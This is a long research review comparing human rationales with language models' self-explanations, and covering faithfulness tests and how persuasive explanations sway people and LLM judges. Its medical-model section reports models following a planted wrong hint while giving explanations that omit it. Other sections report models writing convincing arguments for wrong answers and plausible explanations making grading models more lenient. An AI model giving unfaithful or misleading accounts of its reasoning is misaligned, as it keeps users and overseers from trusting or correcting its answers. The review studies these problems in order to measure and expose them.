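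The participants' reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, but at 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who had not read a file and only guessed how such facts would affect them, gave nearly the same answers as the participants, with correlations between the two groups of 0.77 to 0.99. People were right about intelligence because it is widely known that good grades suggest it.

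If this theory is right, annotators who all highlight "miserable" may agree because they share an idea of what makes a review negative, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them knows what swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be especially bad at noticing the effects of order, context and things that did not happen. Difficulty noticing what did not happen matters for neutral pairs in e-SNLI, which are often labeled neutral because some information is missing.

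Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stockings study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper could accurately describe comparing the fabrics without knowing that the layout of the table had influenced the comparison.

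### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a more direct method to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants pairs of women's photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

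Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everything they reported afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. Some explained the supposed choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Their explanations were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for choices they had really made. But some participants gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so the explanations sometimes still reflected the real choice.

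*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found much the same in a text annotation task. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then wrote down why. On four trials each, they were shown the response they had rejected and told they had chosen it. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised its "specific and accurate information".

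Wu acknowledges that some participants may have noticed and said nothing. Most people also probably don't have strong preferences between two unfamiliar chatbot answers. But the result still shows that a fluent written reason is weak evidence of how an annotator decided.

### Evidence that people do know

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as considering only one attribute.

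The correlation between each participant's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Many participants used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Shared theories can't easily explain this accuracy. Morris and colleagues showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which suggests that the participants knew something about their decisions that an observer could not infer.

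The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues listed the possible influences and told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, while the shoppers had no reason to consider position. A reader of the Corwin review can probably report that the pacing mattered more than the cast, but may not notice that the opening sentence affected how they read the rest, or that an old dislike of the director made the complaints more convincing.

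### Reporting a decision or justifying a label

Most annotators in these datasets were not reporting how they had made a decision. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) collects the questions that researchers asked them. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to "justify" why a review was positive or negative. FEVER's annotators had to consider whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or reject the claim. The e-SNLI annotators were given the label first, so they had no decision of their own to report.

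Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for language models that explain people's choices. A model that is given a choice and writes reasons for it has produced a rationale but has not shown why the person made that choice. An annotator who starts from a given label is in the same position, except that the annotator is usually explaining why the label is correct.

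An agreement score therefore often compares a report with a justification, and would do so even if people had perfect access to their own thinking.

The distinction also means that some of the psychological evidence does not count against human rationales. A mathematician may guess from a picture that a theorem is true and later prove it in another way. The proof is a poor report of how she came to believe the theorem, but it can still be valid, and other mathematicians can check it. Similarly, a sentence that gives an album's title and release date supports the claim about 1997 regardless of how the annotator found it. Annotators answering FEVER's question even run a kind of sufficiency test, with a person instead of a model.

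Tan is sceptical that people can always give valid justifications, partly because people also explain incorrect labels. Even people who know the right answer may be unable to explain it. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Everyday explanations also leave out steps. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be at a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that they are at a festival. The written explanation, "The men are attending the festival," repeats the hypothesis without showing why it follows.

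An incomplete justification can still be valid, and a second reader can often supply the missing step. The larger problem is with what Tan calls discovery tasks, where the correct label depends on what happens in the world instead of on human judgment, such as how popular a message becomes or whether a treatment works. In Evidence Inference, a doctor can mark the sentence containing a trial report's finding that a drug lowered blood pressure, and a colleague can check it by reading the report. If the task were to predict from a patient's notes whether the drug would work, the doctor could mark equally sensible sentences, but rereading the notes would not show whether they were the right ones.

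## How language models' own explanations compare with human rationales

Researchers can also ask a language model, as they ask annotators, which words decided a text's label. In a typical experiment, the model labels a text and then names those words in response to a second prompt. The researchers score the named words against the human highlights, then do the same for the highest-scoring words from an attribution method applied to the same model. Finally, they mask each set of words in the text, ask for the label again and record the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose label changes.

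*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from e-SNLI. The premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball", and the hypothesis is that ten children are playing. The human annotator marked "five" and "ten", which contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten". Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, named "children" and "playing", which occur in both sentences and so don't show the contradiction.

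Most of the comparisons below use models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are an outdated guide to what language models can do. The reasons the studies disagree still apply to newer models.

### Two studies with opposite results

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found that self-explanations match human rationales much better than attributions do. This is the study of forced-labour texts mentioned earlier under another title. It tested four open models: Llama2-13B, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. For sentiment, the models classified 263 English extracts from film reviews, each highlighted by about eight people, and another 250 in English, Danish and Italian, with two annotators per language. The harder task was detecting signs of forced labour in English news articles.

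The attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It passes the model's score for its answer back through the network, layer by layer, dividing the score among the words. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| Texts | Self-explanations and people | LRP and people |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, English | 0.53 to 0.60 (Mixtral: 0.32 to 0.35) | Slight at best |
| Film reviews, Danish and Italian | 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama3, mostly lower for the others | About 0 |
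| Forced labour | 0.06 to 0.44 | About 0 |

The range for forced labour is wide because some signs are easier to find than others. Kappa was at most 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability but reached 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, which has more obvious keywords. Brandl and Eberle also masked the words selected by human highlights, self-explanations and LRP, and found that masking each set lowered the models' confidence by a similar amount overall. They concluded that self-explanations were closer to human rationales than LRP was, and about as faithful.

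Fayyaz and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested three open models on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of about 100 short biographies that the model sorts by medical occupation. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task). The table gives token F1 for the model's self-explanation and for the best of three attribution methods, one based on attention and two on gradients.

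| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Self-explanation, before | Best attribution, before | Self-explanation, after | Best attribution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-2-7B | 38% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-3-8B | 38% | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
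| FEVER | Llama-2-7B | 45% | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral-7B | 90% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-2-7B | 87% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-3-8B | 83% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Random words scored 0.27 on e-SNLI, 0.34 on FEVER and 0.22 on MedicalBios. Taking the best of three methods in each case gives attributions a slight advantage, but without it they would still score higher in most of the comparisons on e-SNLI and FEVER.

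### Why the results differ

The models' ability to do the task explains much of the disagreement. Before fine-tuning, all three models were accurate on MedicalBios, where their self-explanations beat every attribution method. On e-SNLI, which has three labels, their accuracy was close to chance. Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement by asking each model for the words that supported the correct label, even if the model had chosen another, so a model that failed the task often had to justify an answer it had not given. Brandl and Eberle asked for reasons only after a correct answer, and their models labelled at least 84% of the film reviews correctly. Their sentiment results therefore resemble those for MedicalBios.

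Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on e-SNLI, but Llama-3's self-explanations moved further from the human highlights as its labels improved. Over ten rounds of training, the correlation between its accuracy and the agreement of its self-explanations with those highlights was −0.90, so accuracy alone does not explain agreement. Fine-tuning trained the models to produce labels, which may have weakened their ability to follow other instructions, such as a request to name important words. Attribution methods start from the label, so they don't depend on that ability.

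The FEVER results also suggest that models had trouble following instructions. The self-explanations of all three open models scored lower on FEVER than randomly chosen words, both before and after fine-tuning. Fayyaz and colleagues report that models sometimes gave the wrong number of words or words that were not in the text. GPT-4 Turbo, which follows instructions better, scored 0.43.

Agreement also depends on whether the prompt limits how many words the model can select. In Brandl and Eberle's first trials, the models selected 80% of the words in film reviews where people had marked about 30%. They then limited each answer to the number of words that people had marked in that review. Fayyaz and colleagues tested prompts with and without the human word count, and including it raised GPT-3.5's token F1 on MedicalBios from 0.43 to 0.54. A user who asks a chatbot for its reasons can't supply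 that number, so published scores probably overstate the agreement in ordinary use.

Agreement also varied by attribution method. LRP hardly agreed with people, while the gradient methods did clearly better than randomly chosen words on MedicalBios. Brandl and Eberle found that the most relevant words were typically in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a label. If most of the influence comes from the instructions, the scores for words in the review may be mostly noise. LRP could then be right about the model and still disagree with annotators, who never highlighted the instructions.

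The removal test has the same problem with weak models. Before fine-tuning, masking the entire text changed none of Mistral's answers on e-SNLI. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. A model that gives nearly the same answer to everything will fail a removal test whichever words the researchers mask.

The masking test worked better after fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, masking the words identified by the best attribution method changed 46% to 50% of the answers, and masking the human highlights changed 50% or 51%. Masking the words that Mistral and Llama-3 named changed only 16% and 22%, less than masking random words did. This may be partly because the models named too few words.

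### Do more human-like explanations tend to be more faithful?

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, an early paper on the problem, warned in 2024 that convincing self-explanations might not match how a model reached its answer. Fayyaz and colleagues' results provide some evidence on whether explanations that are more convincing also tend to be more faithful. Their data can be used to compare self-explanations with one of the gradient methods in 12 cases, nine with the fine-tuned models and three with the original models on MedicalBios, where those models were already accurate. In eight of the 12, the explanation that agreed more with human rationales also had the higher flip rate.

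All four exceptions are on MedicalBios. Two of them involve differences of about three texts, too few to mean much. The other two, for Mistral and Llama-2, are clearer:

| Model before fine-tuning, on MedicalBios | Token F1, self-explanation | Token F1, gradient method | Flip rate, self-explanation | Flip rate, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 19% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 21% | 37% |
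| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 37% | 29% |

Choosing the explanation that looked more human would have been wrong for Llama-2, where that explanation had a much lower flip rate than the other, but right for Llama-3.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, report a positive correlation for free-text explanations. They measured faithfulness with activation patching, which intervenes in the model's internal calculations. In one of their examples, a sentence describes girls in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether one can infer that the curtains are red. The method needs three kinds of run:

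1. In the clean run, the model reads the original text, and the researchers save its internal states. A state is the list of numbers that represents one word at one layer of the network.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a version in which "red" replaces "blue", so the original answer is no longer correct.
3. In a patched run, the model reads the corrupted text again, but the researchers replace one state with the saved one from the clean run.

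If the patch makes the original answer $y$ more likely again, that state carried information that mattered for the answer. For the word at position $i$ and layer $l$, the effect is

$$C_{i,l} = p_{\text{patched}}(y) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$$

Repeating this for every position and layer gives a grid of effects, $C_a$. The researchers then calculate a second grid, $C_e$, for the words of the model's explanation instead of its answer. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which is high when the same internal states matter for both. A high score does not show that the explanation is true, because an explanation could depend on the same states as the answer and still misdescribe their role.

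Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, each with and without training to follow instructions. They compared each model's faithfulness score with the plausibility of its explanations on two datasets, e-SNLI and ComVE (a test of whether statements make sense). The correlation was positive on both and stronger on ComVE. They urge caution because the sample is small, and each correlation rests on only six models.

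Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o, not people, rated the explanations' plausibility, using human-written ones as references. One of its six questions was whether the explanation accurately described how the model had reached its answer, which GPT-4o could not know from the text. Better models may also do better on every measure. On ComVE, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.85 between the six models' accuracy and their faithfulness, so plausibility may add little information about faithfulness beyond what accuracy already provides.

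Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on ERASER's versions of Movie Reviews and e-SNLI. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, then labelled the edited version. The researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation if the label changed, and measured agreement with humans as the share of edits that fell inside human highlights.

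Larger models scored higher on both faithfulness (rank correlation with size 0.87) and agreement with human rationales (0.78). On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits reversed its own label 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest. The share of edits inside human highlights rose from 33% to 50%.

The pattern has exceptions even across models. *LExT* (2025) compared models on medical questions and found that MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral, two models built for medicine, gave plausible explanations but did poorly on faithfulness, while general-purpose Llama and Gemma models did well on both.

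### Comparing models and judging one model's explanations

A correlation across models does not support certain conclusions about any one model's explanations. In this invented example, a weak and a strong model each give three explanations. Each cell shows agreement with people, then faithfulness.

| Model | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
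| Strong | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The model with the higher average agreement is also more faithful, but within each model, the explanation people would like best is the least faithful.

Different uses of agreement scores therefore need different evidence. A correlation between agreement and faithfulness across models could justify using agreement to choose a model, provided agreement adds information beyond accuracy, which is easier to measure. Deciding whether to believe a particular explanation requires a correlation across explanations from the same model. Choosing an attribution method or a prompt requires evidence that, on the same model, the version with higher agreement is usually more faithful.

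Neither Yeo and colleagues nor Kalyvas and colleagues report a correlation across a single model's explanations. Activation patching scores each explanation separately, so this correlation could be calculated.

Kalyvas and colleagues compared three prompts while keeping the model the same. With one, the model first listed the words behind its label and then edited only those words. This prompt produced the highest agreement with people in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers say it lowered faithfulness, but compared with the basic prompt, faithfulness rose in 11 combinations and fell in nine.

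Agreement and faithfulness moved in opposite directions most clearly in the three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, where listing the words first raised agreement and lowered faithfulness on both datasets. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of edits inside human highlights in film reviews rose from 43% to 60%, while the share of reversed labels fell from 92% to 82%. The edits were also smaller, which makes them less likely to reverse a label, so the drop may not mean that the model misidentified its reasons. Still, choosing the prompt by its agreement score would have favored the one that did worse on the faithfulness test.

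Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, compared self-explanations with attention and gradient methods, using two Gemma models and Llama 3 on food recall notices and film review excerpts. On average, the self-explanations agreed better with people than the other methods did. But on the food notices, a method's agreement with people had no clear connection to its faithfulness. Human highlights were among the most faithful explanations on both tasks, which suggests why agreement and faithfulness sometimes coincide.

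Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate people. A model trained on a great deal of human writing about why films are bad can give "badly put together" as a reason without any access to its own workings. On this account, such an explanation is faithful only when the model relies on the evidence people would use.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested image classifiers that could rely on either a known shortcut or other evidence, using training methods that steer a model's explanations. More plausible explanations did not reliably accompany less reliance on the shortcut or better behavior.

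Training models to give more faithful explanations may also not change how people rate those explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained language models so that similar parts of the input influenced their answers and their explanations. Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations. The average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the retrained ones. The original models' ratings were so close to the maximum that the study could hardly have detected an improvement.

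### Medical explanations from newer models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, since replaced by newer ones. The models answered 86% to 92% of 100 medical exam questions correctly and, for each step of their reasoning, quoted a phrase from the question as its basis. When the researchers blacked out these phrases individually, the answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time.

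That figure is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because exam questions often repeat their clues. In one question, the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned the boy's bacterial infections.

Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty by adding a hint instead, which told the models that a particular wrong option was correct. The models then chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint. Of Claude's 100 explanations, 51 mentioned the hint, and an automatic search found no mention of it in any of GPT-5's or Gemini's. An explanation that gives only medical reasons for such an answer omits the hint that changed it, even if those reasons sound sensible.

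Ten laypeople rated the same three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum, and gave all three models favourable ratings for trustworthiness, clarity and practical usefulness. But they did not rate the exam explanations, so the study can't show whether the less faithful explanations were more convincing. It does show that models can get good ratings on one task and fail faithfulness tests on another.

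Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six other models, including MiniMax-M2.5 and Google's MedGemma, with 150 medical exam questions. Each model named the concepts behind its answer, and removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The researchers also reworded the questions without changing their medical content, which by their figures changed the answer about 22% of the time on average. Rewording alters more of the text than removing one concept does, but the two figures are so close that it is hard to say how many of the named concepts mattered.

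Removing a named concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler interpretation is that the models were less certain of their wrong answers, so almost any edit could change them. Consistent with this, answers that varied more when the researchers repeated the same question also changed more often after a removal. Scoring explanations by how often removals change the answer can therefore make the explanation of an uncertain wrong answer look more faithful than that of a confident correct one.

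## When a convincing explanation supports a wrong answer

The medical models that followed a false hint gave sensible medical reasons for the wrong option. The harm from such explanations depends on whether readers believe them. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) discuss this risk as the "white box paradox" in *Explanations considered harmful*. Explanations should help people judge an AI's advice, but a persuasive explanation of bad advice may lead them to trust it. Researchers have tested this by showing right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, to people and to language models acting as judges.

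### Arguments about everyday questions

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against the right answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom". The argument for it was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

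Participants read the argument for an answer, the argument against it, or both, then rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each of the 200 answers in each condition, which gave 3,000 ratings. An earlier study supplied ratings of the same answers without arguments. In this study, "plausibility" refers to the answer, not the explanation.

| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
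|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Difference | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Common sense, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Common sense, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| Difference | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised its rating by 0.47 and 0.45 points when the answer was wrong, and lowered it by 0.26 and 0.44 points when the answer was right. People still preferred the right answers, but the margin shrank by more than 40%.

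Oddly, an argument for a right answer makes people doubt it. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious, so an argument that "bedroom" is plausible makes it sound merely plausible. Some of the drop could also come from differences between raters, since different people gave the ratings without arguments. Such differences can't explain the whole pattern, because wrong answers were rated 0.9 to 1.0 points higher with an argument for them than with one against. The result is weakest for arguments in favour of answers to the social questions, where the overall change in ratings was not quite significant (p = 0.069).

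The researchers also had 17 language models rate the answers. Arguments in favour raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's. They raised the models' ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 ECQA questions, chose a wrong option for each that was only slightly worse than the right one, and told models to convince readers that the wrong option was "definitely correct". Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated how convincing the option was before and after reading the explanation, giving it 1, 3 or 5 points each time.

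| Model that wrote the explanations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large, and even that needs some caution. Ratings before any explanation differ by up to 0.78 between rows, although the wrong answers were apparently the same, so the choice of raters affected the ratings more than the explanations did. The study also didn't test explanations of right answers, which might have made those answers more convincing by just as much.

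The workers rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though every explanation supported a wrong answer. An example from a second task, the kind used in e-SNLI, shows how this can happen. The premise is that two boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the researchers prompted GPT-4 to justify the label "neutral". Its explanation was that the hypothesis leaves out the boys' clothes and the dirt path. This is true, so a reader who checks only the facts will find nothing wrong, but a hypothesis can leave out details and still follow from the premise.

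Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for persuasion strategies in the explanations, and it detected this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the explanations for the second task. They did not count the strategies in explanations of right answers, so the figure doesn't show whether reframing is more common in misleading explanations.

They also report mixed results for three language models in the workers' role, but those results are hard to trust. Each model rated how convincing the wrong options were after reading the explanations, and its average rating is identical to two decimal places whether GPT-4, Claude or GPT-3.5 wrote them. Different explanations should have produced at least slightly different averages.

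### When people cannot check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that their participants probably could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation to some extent. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

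The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other groups each also saw either R1's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the explanation and the arguments using only the question and the answer. The study defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

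| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and explanations arguing for an answer make people accept it whether or not it is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their figures show less harm than this conclusion suggests. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only explanations arguing for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and they raised acceptance of right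 ones by 13.6 points. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so nearly half of the answers they accepted were wrong.

The differences are also small given the size of the study. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about seven percentage points. The largest drop in acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

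Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the explanations in favour and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The reasoning traces may also be flawed accounts of how R1 worked, but participants most often said they were helped by the explanations in favour, which a different model had written without seeing R1's reasoning.

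### When the judge is a language model

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, including answers about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 such models an image, a question and an answer to grade on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models invent things, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

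The answers stayed the same while the explanations changed. Some judges' prompts included the answering model's reasoning, some a plain justification written afterwards, and some an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows averages over the 14 judges, with "probably correct" and "definitely correct" counted as acceptance.

| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
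|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

An increase in both columns could mean that judges have become more lenient, more discerning, or both. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. If a judge accepts a share $H$ of the right answers and $F$ of the wrong ones, then

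$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. $d'$ measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures strictness. Explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while $d'$ rose by less than 0.1, too little to rule out chance. The judges had become more lenient.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers. A developer who checked only accuracy could miss that acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than 12 points.

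Cai and colleagues used two controls to find out what the judges were responding to. Generic text that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing about the question made the judges slightly stricter. Reasoning taken from another question in the same field made them much stricter, raising the share of right answers they rejected by 30.7 percentage points. So the judges did notice whether an explanation supported the answer, but they gave that support too much weight compared with the image.

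Across the 41 techniques, ratings of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. An ordinary justification is enough to make judges accept more of them, which matters for grading because models routinely supply one.

Explanations affected open models most, raising their acceptance of wrong answers by about 20 points. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Warnings in the prompt and instructions to solve the question first gave limited protection that varied between models. Most of the judges were already poor at the task, accepting more than half of the wrong answers without any explanation. Stronger models may be harder to mislead.

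### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and graded the tumours as high or low. The doctors first made their own judgment, then saw an AI's grade with a heat map of the regions that had influenced it. They rated how closely the map matched their clinical judgment, from 0 to 10, and made a final decision.

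The average plausibility rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, the paper estimates that a rating above 5 raised the chance of agreement from 77% to 94%. It treats this as evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more willing to accept the AI's advice.

The data fit that conclusion, but the influence could also run the other way. A doctor who had already graded the tumour as high would probably look at the same part of the scan as an AI that gave the same grade, and would rate its map as a good match. The doctor would then agree with the AI without having been persuaded. The adjustment for easy scans removes only part of this problem. The paper acknowledges that agreement mixes doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who reached the same grade on their own. Since the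 doctors recorded a first judgment, a better test would include only those who initially disagreed with the AI and measure whether a plausible map made them more likely to switch.

The statistical tests also treat the 744 decisions as independent, although many came from the same doctor. The reanalysis does not split the decisions by whether the AI was right, so it can't show how often a plausible map led a doctor into an error.

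### When a person and an AI do better together

The same paper proves two theorems about what acceptance must look like for a person with an AI to do better than either alone. Let $h$ be the accuracy of the person, $m$ the accuracy of the AI, and $a$ the share of the AI's answers that the person accepts. When the person rejects an answer, they use their own. If acceptance is unrelated to whether the AI or the person is right, the accuracy of the team is

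$$t = a\,m + (1-a)\,h$$

If a convincing explanation makes a person equally likely to accept the AI's right and wrong answers, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the person's accuracy and the AI's, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. If the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts 90% of the AI's answers, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79. Accepting every answer would raise it to 0.80.

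Now let the person accept a share $a_r$ of the AI's right answers and a share $a_w$ of its wrong ones:

$$t = m\,a_r + h\,[\,m(1-a_r) + (1-m)(1-a_w)\,]$$

The first term covers right answers that the person accepts. The second covers all the answers the person rejects, of which the person gets a share $h$ right. With $a_r = 0.95$ and $a_w = 0.50$, the team's accuracy is 0.858.

An example with 1,000 cases shows where the improvement comes from. The AI gets 800 right, and the person rejects 40 of those right answers. The person's own answer is wrong in 12 of the 40, so the team loses 12 right answers. The person also rejects 100 of the AI's 200 wrong answers and replaces 70 of them with right ones. The team ends up with 858 right answers.

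When the AI is the more accurate of the two, the team beats it if

$$a_r > \frac{h(1-m)}{m(1-h)}\,a_w + \frac{m-h}{m(1-h)}$$

With the same accuracies, a person who accepts half of the wrong answers must accept more than 71% of the right ones. If convincing explanations lead the person to accept 90% of the wrong answers, the person must accept more than 94% of the right ones.

These results depend on strong assumptions about independence. The second formula assumes that the person is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right, but difficult cases are often difficult for both. If the person still averages 70% but is right on only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, team accuracy falls from 0.858 to 0.831. The formula also assumes that people who reject the AI's answer form their own independently of it. When there are only two possible answers, as in the tumour study, someone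 who rejects the AI's answer might always choose the other one. That person is then right exactly when the AI was wrong, so $h$ no longer describes their accuracy on rejected cases.

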